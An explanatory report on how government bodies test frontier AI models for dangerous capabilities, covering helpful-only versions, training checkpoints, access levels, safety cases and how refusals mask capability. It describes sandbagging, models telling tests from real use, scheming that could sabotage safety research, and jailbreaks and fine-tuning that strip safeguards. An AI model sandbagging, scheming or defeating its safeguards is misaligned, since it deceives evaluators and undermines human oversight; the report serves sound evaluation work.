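# Testing AI models before refusal training, at training checkpoints and after fine-tuning in government capability reviews

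## How a model is made, and which versions of it can be tested

A government capability review is a set of tests that a public body runs on an artificial intelligence (AI) model to find out what it can do, in particular whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. The results bear on whether and how the developer should release the model. Some developers defend a release with an inability argument, the claim that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm, whatever it is asked to do. Training produces a series of versions of a model, and the public version has safeguards that can hide some of its capabilities, so testing that version alone is not enough to check the claim.

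The main government testers are in Britain, the United States and the European Union. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests the most capable ("frontier") models before and after release. It depends on voluntary cooperation because it has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists that missing power among ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety.

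The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also works through voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI appears to have been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) uses that name, and it fits the federal government's switch from "artificial" to "super" intelligence (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

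The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. It has legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, and a developer that fails to provide it faces fines.

### From raw text to a released product

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights gradually, and a checkpoint is a copy that the developer saves during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes the stages of model development in order, though in practice they often overlap.

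The developer first collects and cleans a vast amount of text, images and other data, sometimes removing material that contains dangerous knowledge. In pretraining, the model then predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in billions or trillions of examples, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model and usually several earlier checkpoints, any of which the developer could give to a tester. A base model contains a great deal of knowledge but is hard to test because it simply continues text. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same kind, so a poor score may mean only that the tester framed the task badly.

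Training the model to follow instructions deals with this. It is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on chosen data or rewards. Here the data are example requests with good responses, and the resulting version answers when asked something.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. The reward may come from human preferences between answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training (everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning) and from extra computing at the time of use, more than from larger models. A base model, or a checkpoint from early in reinforcement learning, refuses little but may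 also lack skills that the released model has, so testing it could underestimate the released model's maximum capability.

Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, again by examples or rewards. It often isn't the last stage of training. When it is, the checkpoint saved just before it is ideal for a capability test, because that version is fully skilled and has not been trained to refuse. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that a developer may train for several goals at once, including refusal, so that no separate earlier version exists. The developer must then make a helpful-only model, which follows instructions and does not refuse harmful ones. It can do this by running the later stages without the refusal material, or by training the refusals back out.

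Bowen and colleagues also say that a helpful-only model should refuse nothing and should do about as well as the released model, or better, on uncontroversial tasks. A reviewer with both versions can check the second condition on ordinary coding or chemistry questions. A helpful-only model that has become worse at harmless tasks is a poor guide to performance on harmful ones. A model's label may not show how often it refuses. In developers' published safety tests, Bowen and colleagues found that Anthropic had used a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it refused, and that Meta had described models as "without guardrails" although they still refused some requests. The safer general term is "reduced-safeguard model", which covers any version that a developer supplies with some protections weakened or removed, including helpful-only models.

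Finally, the developer builds a product around the weights. It adds monitoring, account controls and filters, which are typically smaller models that check inputs and outputs and block harmful content. Together with refusal training, these make up the safeguards. The developer may also add scaffolding, software that lets the model plan, use tools and work through long tasks. Filters sit outside the weights, so a developer can switch them off for a tester without retraining the model. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that this happened when AISI measured the cyber skills of two models in July 2026. Switching off the filters doesn't remove the refusals trained into the weights, so a model "with safeguards disabled" can still refuse requests.

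Developers keep fine-tuning models after release, which creates new versions. Models also change while a review is under way, so the version a tester receives some weeks before release may differ from the one the public gets.

### What a model can do and what it is willing to do

If a tester asks a model for help with a step in making a pathogen more dangerous, the model scores zero whether it refuses or tries and gets the biology wrong. Only the wrong answer gives the tester some evidence about capability, because a refusal shows only that the model was unwilling to help, which the right wording or a little retraining might change.

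The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) already listed tests for dangerous capabilities separately from tests for a model's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that neither users nor developers want. The distinction matters for release decisions. Bowen and colleagues argue that a model with weak refusals but no dangerous capabilities may still be safe to release, although the developer should fix its safeguards before building a more capable model. If a model has dangerous capabilities but refuses reliably, they suggest that the developer might offer it through an API (an interface that lets outsiders send requests to a model on the developer's servers) but should not release the weights, because users could then remove the refusals.

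Removing a model's refusals does not by itself bring out everything it can do. A test score shows a level the model can reach, but its best may be higher. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, computing time or fine-tuning. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, the AI Security Institute reported that its testers rewrite prompts, adjust settings such as the randomness of the model's answers, fine-tune on questions from the field under test, get round safeguards, and build scaffolding that gives the model internet access or lets it make repeated attempts. Even so, the institute judged that it had a long way to go before it could claim to reach the level that a well-motivated user might. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a tester obtained and the score such a user could obtain.

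Tests can also overstate a model's ability, which happens when testers tune their prompts on the same questions they later use for scoring. AISI therefore uses separate questions for tuning and scoring.

A model sandbags when it performs below its real ability on a test. It might do this as a strategy of its own, or because somebody trained it to fail on particular questions. In 2024 AISI treated sandbagging as a worry about future systems. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model would need this ability, among others, to sandbag strategically, but having it does not prove that a model does so.

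A low score on a dangerous task can therefore come from real inability, refusal, weak elicitation or sandbagging. Only real inability supports the developer's argument, and a reviewer cannot identify the cause from the score alone.

A developer would make that argument in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. A safety case breaks a main claim into smaller claims that together would establish it, and attaches evidence to each. For an AI model, the main claim might be that release through an API will not seriously increase the risk of cyberattacks. A smaller claim might be that the model cannot break into a well-defended network, with failed attempts in a test environment as the evidence. The AI Security Institute has published guidance on writing this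 kind of case for a system without offensive cyber capabilities. The format helps a reviewer mainly by exposing the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claims, such as the unstated premise that the testers' attempts were good ones.

### How much access a tester gets

Testers and developers have lacked a common vocabulary for describing access to models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that sorts access by what the tester can do with the model.

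Black-box access means that a tester can send prompts to a model and read its outputs. Access to helpful-only models and checkpoints also counts as black-box if the tester can only send them prompts. So do access to the model's written reasoning and the ability to switch filters on and off. The phrase "black-box access" in a published review could therefore describe a week with the public product, or a month with unfiltered, non-refusing versions from several points in training.

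Grey-box access also lets the tester fine-tune the model on data of their choice and see some of its internals, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next token. A tester who has only the outputs must ask the same question many times and count the successes to estimate the model's success rate. With the probabilities, the tester can get an equally steady estimate from far fewer runs.

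White-box access gives a tester full access to the model's internal states and allows fine-tuning with a custom loss function, the formula that measures error during training. In ordinary fine-tuning on text, the loss is the sum of −log *p* over the tokens in the examples, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and training reduces this sum. A tester using custom data changes the examples but keeps the same formula. Changing the formula as well lets the tester directly target behavior that examples express only indirectly, for instance by adding a penalty on the internal patterns that accompany a refusal.

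Charnock and colleagues then combine model access with information and time into three access levels, each of which includes the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions and control of filters | Minimal, such as the standing instructions given to the model | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk |
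| AL2 | Adds grey-box access, including unfiltered fine-tuning on custom data | Substantial, such as the developer's own test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds white-box access, including fine-tuning with a custom loss function | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step-changes in capability, or releases that hinge on the results |

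Charnock and colleagues based the levels on their interpretation of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, under which developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, a term the code does not define. They match AL1 to what the code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to methods beyond the state of the art, and they accept that others may read the code differently. They think developers can already provide AL2. The evidence for AL3 comes from models with public weights, and they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

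The testers' requests look fairly modest on this scale. In its 2024 paper, the AI Security Institute said that good evaluations need a helpful-only version alongside the one for release, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning through an API. The first two fall within AL1, and fine-tuning falls within AL2 provided that the developer does not filter the tester's training data. A year earlier, the UK government had listed secure fine-tuning, tests at checkpoints during training, and versions without safeguards among practices for developers to consider, but had made none of them compulsory.

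## The inability argument and the premises a reviewer must check

One success in a test is enough to show that a model has a dangerous capability, but a failure can have causes other than inability. A developer who makes an inability argument therefore relies on assumptions about the tests as well as the results, and a government reviewer has to check both.

Three papers set out most of these assumptions. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) described the general form of the argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), whose authors included four AISI researchers, developed it for cyberattacks. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) applied it to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Together, the papers yield an argument with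 five premises. The adversary in these premises may be a criminal, a state or, for scheming, the model itself.

1. The developer has identified every realistic way in which an adversary could use the model to cause the harm.
2. If the model fails a set of safe substitute tests (proxy tasks), it cannot make any of those scenarios succeed.
3. The version that failed the tests is at least as capable as any version the adversary could obtain.
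4. The testers came close to getting the performance that the adversary could get.
5. Nothing will raise the model's capability while it is in use.

If all five premises are true, the model cannot cause the harm, but if any one is false, a dangerous model could still score low. The premise about versions needs more attention than it got in 2024. Clymer and colleagues build it into their definition by imagining a model with every restriction removed, as if the developer had published the weights. The template by Goemans and colleagues has no separate claim about which version the testers used. A reviewer should ask for one, because a developer usually has several versions that refuse at different rates.

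### From an attack on infrastructure to a test score

Goemans and colleagues start from the claim that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. They leave "unacceptable" to judgement because they think nobody can yet reliably tie test scores to a numerical level of risk. They then separate familiar kinds of attack from new ones and rely on tests only for the familiar kinds, since nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. The developer has to watch for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case when they appear and be ready to take the model offline.

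Each risk model the developer lists combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the paper's main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with no real security background, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks. The method is finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and the target is critical national infrastructure such as the water or energy supply. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

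Testers cannot try that on a real power grid, so they use capture-the-flag exercises as proxies, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set of exercises covers finding vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them. Testers set the pass mark by measuring how well apprentices do with only internet search. Suppose, using invented figures, that apprentices solve 40% of the finding tasks and the model solves 25% with hints from a tester. This result supports the claim that the model performs below apprentice level on the exercises. That in turn supports the claim that it cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level at finding real vulnerabilities. If the result for exploitation is similar, the developer can rule out this risk model and go on to the next.

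Each step needs its own support. Experts or experiments have to show that success in the exercises predicts success against real infrastructure, and independent reviewers should read the transcripts of the runs. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", or ways the case could be wrong. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks the model does badly on.

They allow a developer to focus on the easiest risk models, on the grounds that a model too weak to help a beginner is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This shortcut looks doubtful, because a model could fail to help a beginner and still save a specialist weeks of work.

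### How each premise can fail

Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed procedure for showing that a list of scenarios is complete. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so a developer cannot list them, though a government reviewer may know about them. A developer can also narrow the list. According to the commentator Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic did this in May 2026. Its description of the threat from new biological and chemical weapons had covered models that could significantly help attackers, but the revised description covers only models that could stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. Mowshowitz objected that this treats a shortage of such experts as the only obstacle that matters. If he is right, the list omits models that greatly speed up a team with its own experts, and no test score would reveal the gap. Special access does little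 to help a reviewer check this premise, although testers who explore freely with a helpful-only model may find an ability that nobody had thought to list.

Proxy tasks can be too strict about what counts as success. A capture-the-flag exercise is scored pass or fail, so a model that finds the flaw but gets stuck on the last command scores zero, even if a person with modest skills could finish the job. Goemans and colleagues suggest adding trials in which people attempt the tasks with and without the model's help. These trials are expensive, and the volunteers may not try as hard as a real attacker would. With a helpful-only model, testers can make the proxy tasks more realistic by including steps that the public version would refuse to attempt.

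Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 show how the premise about versions can fail. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. A reviewer who tested only Fable on virology would mostly measure its safeguards, and would learn little about what an approved laboratory could do with Mythos or what a thief could do with the weights.

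Gaps in training cause a less obvious failure. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz attributes that model's relative weakness in cyber offence and biology partly to Anthropic avoiding the relevant training. Its low scores may be accurate for the released version, but someone able to supply the missing training could make it stronger. All three kinds of access are therefore relevant to this premise. Testing a helpful-only model approximates what an adversary could get by removing refusals, and fine-tuning the model approximates what one could get by retraining it. Checkpoints let a reviewer see whether an earlier version could do something that the final one apparently cannot.

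How much elicitation a test needs depends on the adversary. A few well-chosen prompts may be enough to match a beginner's efforts, but a state might have scaffolding, fine-tuning and a private collection of software vulnerabilities that no tester can match. Even fine-tuning on good examples can fail to bring out a model's full ability. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that could solve hard physics problems by running simulations. If testers fine-tune it only on pencil-and-paper derivations, it will try fewer simulations, and the test will understate its ability.

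Clymer and colleagues nevertheless regard fine-tuning on human demonstrations as the best available check. If testers train the model on experts' solutions to the proxy tasks and it still fails, that is strong evidence of inability. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence, because it can reward only successes the model happens to reach.

Short access periods also limit elicitation. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before release, half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose for their lowest access level. It ran five tasks to assess whether the model would speed up AI research, and stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic cites external testing as consistent with its own conclusion about AI research, which is fair as long as nobody treats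 that testing as an independent check of the threshold.

Testing checkpoints helps detect sandbagging. Balesni and colleagues suggest testing models each time their general ability rises by a set amount and looking for breaks in the trend. If a model keeps improving at ordinary tasks while its scores on dangerous ones suddenly flatten or drop, the testers should investigate. The method works only if dangerous capabilities grow fairly smoothly, but some may appear abruptly.

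Capability can also rise after release without any change to the weights. Clymer and colleagues give the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step. Its discovery brought large gains, and a team that had tested a model shortly before would have underestimated what users could soon do with it. A model that keeps learning during use could also become more capable, for instance by picking up missing steps in weapons work from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. A reviewer can fine-tune the model to measure how much a little extra training changes the scores, and can test a series of checkpoints to help forecast later gains.

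For this reason Clymer and colleagues want developers to show a margin of safety. Let *S* be the best score that testers obtained and *T* the score at which the model becomes dangerous. Let *G* be the elicitation gap, including any difference between the version tested and the adversary's version, and *D* the further rise during deployment. The inability argument then requires

*S* + *G* + *D* < *T*.

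Testers observe *S* and can estimate *T* from human baselines, but they have to infer *G* and *D*. With a model as weak as GPT-2, an early OpenAI system, *T* − *S* was so large that even big errors in *G* and *D* would not have mattered. As *S* approaches *T*, the conclusion depends increasingly on the estimates of *G* and *D*. Helpful-only versions and fine-tuning are valuable because they let testers measure part of *G*.

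### Unable without restrictions, or unable as served

"The model cannot do this" can mean that the model could not do the task even with all restrictions removed, or that it cannot do the task as the company serves it to customers. Clymer and colleagues compare the model to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant or because the robber is in jail. They count only the infant as a case of inability. The jail represents a control argument, which depends on restrictions the developer imposes.

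Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June 2026, shows how much the two claims can differ. Anthropic judged in its system card (the document that a developer publishes about a model's tests) that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It nonetheless offered the same underlying model to customers as Fable 5, behind stronger filters. Anthropic could defend that release only with claims about the product as served, with its filters.

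A developer might argue that a regulator should ask only for evidence that the product is safe with its filters in place. Customers of a closed product never hold the weights, so if the filters reliably stop dangerous requests, what an unfiltered copy could do doesn't affect the public. On this view, requiring developers to show that the model itself lacks dangerous capabilities would keep useful products off the market because of versions that no outsider can use.

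Outsiders may get past the restrictions. A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that defeats a model's safeguards, and users together may put far more effort into finding one than evaluators did. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, but this is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough. Some of the people the filters must stop are also skilled. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons.

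The filters also change. About two months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, so the change may have reduced safety only slightly. But a review of the product served in June would have been out of date by August.

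A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and train out the refusals. Clymer and colleagues therefore make secure weights a precondition of any control argument. A reviewer who accepts the weaker claim about capability must also examine the developer's security.

Customer filters offer no assurance about use inside the company, where a model may be at work before the public sees it. Balesni and colleagues stress that scheming could do damage at that stage, for example if a model sabotaged safety research or tampered with the training data of its successor. They break the risk down as

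P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it schemes).

An inability argument can address the first factor, by showing that the model cannot plan this way, or the last factor, by showing that it could not do serious harm even if it tried. Neither version relies on the product's filters. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic treats internal use as the more likely source of catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment.

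New services raise a similar problem when they give people a version of the model that the original review did not cover. For example, a developer might start selling fine-tuning, which lets customers change the weights, or open a programme that gives vetted users looser filters.

The developer's objection still holds for some decisions. Suppose the weights are secure, the company sells no fine-tuning, internal use has its own safety case, and the adversary of concern is the beginner with $1,000. Evidence about the product as served may be enough to approve it, particularly since the company can withdraw it if a serious jailbreak appears. This reasoning does not apply to a model with public weights, because nobody can recall it and its users can remove the restrictions.

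Even where the objection holds, the developer is making a control argument and must give the reviewer the evidence that kind of argument needs. Low scores from a filtered product reveal little about how hard the filters are to bypass, so the reviewer should ask for determined attacks on them. The reviewer also needs some measure of the model's underlying capability to decide how strong the filters must be, because an occasional leak matters little if the model is weak.

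### Where the argument stands in late 2026

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely first on inability arguments, then on control, and later on evidence that models behave well even when they could do harm. They rated capability tests as potentially strong evidence but doubted the tests would work for much more powerful systems, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities. Balesni and colleagues also expected inability arguments to become harder to make as models took on more complex tasks and became able to sandbag.

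That shift has happened for some harms and some models. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity, in Anthropic's view, limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, and the company released it with the expanded biological safeguards it had applied to Fable 5. Anthropic's safety case therefore relies on a control argument for known weapons, but it still argues from inability for new ones. It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not overcome several weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2.

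Anthropic's reasoning in other areas is also mixed. It still judged, with some uncertainty, that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 could give only limited help to would-be weapon makers who lacked the ability themselves. For cyberattacks, it relies heavily on filters, and it widened their safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model had become more capable. On misalignment, it first argues that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then adds claims about their behaviour and about safeguards.

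In June 2026 Anthropic called the CB-2 decision a "much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It admitted that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That would apparently have put the model over the CB-2 threshold under the wording that Mowshowitz says applied before the May revision. In September Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty", and in November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2.

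*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence for the November judgement. Anthropic had people work with Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work and cited literature that was only superficially relevant.

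The model saved a great deal of time, and the inability claim depends on its poor scientific judgement. That is a reasonable basis for saying that it cannot replace a leading expert, but two of the premises look weak. First, the teams reported significant operational problems, some of which may have come from the product and its tools rather than the model. A better-equipped adversary might avoid those problems, so the low feasibility scores could partly reflect weak elicitation. Second, Mowshowitz complains that nobody outside can tell what score would have triggered the threshold, whereas the cyber template sets a pass mark for its proxy tasks. He agrees with the decision but is not convinced that the method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. In an outside review of the earlier judgement on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that that judgement depended on labour-intensive human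 evaluations.

The passages that Mowshowitz quotes also leave unclear how freely the tested version would answer. They identify it only as Claude Mythos 5.2, the version with the more permissive safeguards. Mythos is a better choice than Fable, but it is not necessarily a helpful-only model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having looser ones. It lists the helpful-only version separately and reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Unless the card specifies otherwise, its results come from the final versions of Mythos or Fable. Anthropic's summary of the biology results for Opus 5.5 does not specify which version was tested, although it specifies a helpful-only version for a test of covert influence campaigns. If the November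 participants used Mythos 5.2 as vetted customers receive it, any remaining refusals could have lowered the quality of their reports. A reviewer could check this by repeating part of the exercise with a helpful-only version.

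## Models without refusal training

A helpful-only model must be as capable as the released model and, according to Bowen and colleagues, comply fully with any request it can help with. If a version is less capable or less willing than this, its low scores on dangerous tasks are weak evidence of inability. Base models, jailbroken models and release models with their filters off can all have this problem.

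A base model hasn't learned to follow instructions, but testers can't assume it will never refuse. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) measured how often the base model Olmo-3-7B-Base refused 450 safe and unsafe prompts when the researchers supplied different openings for its answers.

A jailbreak may work on one question and fail on the next, so a tester who relies on jailbreaks has to check on each task whether the model's answer reflects its full ability.

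A release model can still refuse strongly with its filters off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, without its production filters, the model refused jailbreak prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity at high rates. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. A tester who asks almost entirely about weapons might be flagged this way, unless OpenAI exempts the account.

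### Two ways to make a helpful-only model

Saving a copy of the model just before refusal training works only if that training is a separate stage at the end. A developer might instead use a single reinforcement learning run that mixes chemistry problems with dangerous requests, and reward the model both for solving the problems and for declining the requests. A copy from early in that run would refuse less but be worse at chemistry, and no copy would have the full chemistry skills without the refusals.

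OpenAI's description of Astra suggests that its training is mixed in roughly this way. OpenAI's models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and OpenAI says this reasoning helps them follow its safety policies. It also built protections for users under 18 into post-training and made changes to improve alignment at stages from choosing pretraining data to grading reinforcement learning.

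Safety training can start during pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models complied with more harmless requests if the interventions came earlier in pretraining. That gives developers a commercial reason to start early, and if they do, even the base model will have had some safety training.

A developer with no earlier copy free of refusal training has to train a separate version. It can repeat post-training without the refusal material, but the resulting model will have somewhat different strengths from the released one. Fine-tuning the released model to remove its refusals takes less compute and starts from the model that people will use, but it may leave some refusals in place or damage other skills.

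Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 models, whose weights are public. The models refused far less often but kept their accuracy on WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry knowledge that could contribute to weapons work. Removing refusals therefore need not remove knowledge, though multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model is still as good at long practical tasks.

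### How refusals hide capability

Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer sets 200 tasks and treats a model as dangerous if it can solve 30% of them. The release model solves 28, fails 112 and refuses 60. If it could have solved none of the refused tasks, its true score is 28 out of 200, or 14%. If it could have solved all of them, its true score is 88 out of 200, or 44%. In general, if a model solves *s* of *N* tasks and refuses *r*, its capability *c* on those tasks satisfies

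*s*/*N* ≤ *c* ≤ (*s* + *r*)/*N*.

The 30% threshold falls inside this range, so the test doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. The width of the range is *r*/*N*, the refusal rate. Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't narrow the range, because the model will refuse the same share of them.

The reviewer then gives the 200 tasks to a helpful-only version, which attempts them all and solves 40, or 20%. If the tasks are a fair sample of their kind, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 26%. The whole interval is below 30%, so the reviewer can conclude that this version is under the threshold with this much elicitation.

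Ignoring the refused tasks and reporting 28 successes in 140 attempts also gives 20%, but only because the invented model is equally good at the tasks it refuses. Real refusals cluster on the tasks that look most dangerous, where the success rate could be quite different. To reach the threshold, the model would have to solve 32 of the 60 refused tasks, or 53%. A reviewer may find that unlikely in a model that solves 20% of the rest, but this is a guess, because nobody has seen the model try the refused tasks.

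The range also holds only if the model tried on the 112 tasks it failed. Models can hold back without openly refusing. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* sorts answers into four classes, including partial refusals and answers that comply but do not help. A pass-or-fail test would count both as failures. OpenAI's main safety measure for Astra is the rate of "safe completions", meaning responses that its policies do not disallow. A polite answer that leaves out the dangerous step could qualify. The release model's true score could therefore be higher than 44%.

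Charnock and colleagues suggest that access to a model's written reasoning can help testers distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from a real limit on its capabilities. Testers also have to avoid counting every answer that isn't a refusal as a success. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, the automatic grader's "harmful" label covered answers that only began to comply or repeated the request.

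### The case for reporting results from both versions

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues argued that developers should test models both before and after "mitigations", their term for refusal training and filters. Developers would report what the model can do before mitigations, how reliably it refuses afterwards, and how easily attackers can bypass the protections. Where publishing the details would be risky, Bowen and colleagues want developers to share them confidentially with government bodies. Developers would also give those bodies the pre-mitigation models.

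Their survey of developers' reports found that few came close to this. OpenAI did best. Its system card for o1 compared versions of the model before and after mitigations on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. Anthropic had reported results for Claude 3 and 3.5 only before mitigations. Google had reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only after mitigations, although customers could remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on unrestricted data.

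Meta published one sentence on chemical and biological risks for Llama 3.1, without saying which version it had tested. Alibaba's report on Qwen-2 included a cursory safety evaluation, and DeepSeek's report on V3 included none. Outside testers, including METR and the British institute, had mainly worked with post-mitigation models, possibly because they could not get others.

Bowen and colleagues had no pre-mitigation models from the leading companies, so their case study is only an illustration. They estimated capability from the WMDP-Chem benchmark, whose questions are mild enough that released models almost never refuse them. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. They also turned some of the questions into open-ended requests that resembled real attempts to get help with chemical weapons. GPT-4o complied with about half of these requests, and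 the other models with 10–15%.

If 60% accuracy is too high, o1 might still be suitable for release through an API because it usually refuses, while GPT-4o would need better protections first. Capability scores alone would not have distinguished o1 from GPT-4o, nor would refusal rates alone have distinguished it from Gemini. Only 39 open-ended requests remained after filtering, so 10–15% means about four to six answers. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter version of their argument, that the thresholds were arbitrary.

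They also consider the objection that a safety case needs only one good argument, so a developer could stop testing if the pre-mitigation model has no dangerous capabilities. They reply that refusal rates are still useful for planning, because the rates show whether the protections would be ready for a more capable model. That is a good reason to collect them, but if a well-made helpful-only version fails the dangerous tasks, the inability argument does not depend on how often the product refuses.

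It is more important to have results from both versions when the helpful-only version does well. In the invented example, refusals reduce solved tasks from 40 to 28. If 40 were too many, the developer would have to explain why 28 was acceptable, even before anyone tried to jailbreak the model.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 comes closer to what Bowen and colleagues wanted than the Claude reports they surveyed. Refusals had been lowering scores in expert red teaming (attempts to draw out dangerous help), trials with human participants and automated tests on known biological weapons, so Anthropic took several of those scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. It separately measured how Mythos 5.1 responds to harmful requests and how robust the safeguards are. Anthropic also gives outside evaluators a version with harmlessness training, a version without it,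 or both.

The card's biology results do not compare helpful-only and release scores on the same test, so readers can't work out how much difference the refusals made. The labelling is inconsistent here too. Anthropic attributes all the evaluations in the risk chapter to the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but says a few pages later that some scores came from the helpful-only snapshot.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

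The results of a study of what people can achieve with a model's help also depend on which version of the model they use. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public randomised trial of this kind, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

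The participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded at all three, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The trial ran the models with safety classifiers off, so filters cannot explain the result. Hong and colleagues list the companies' ordinary models, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and do not describe them as helpful-only. These models presumably kept their refusal training.

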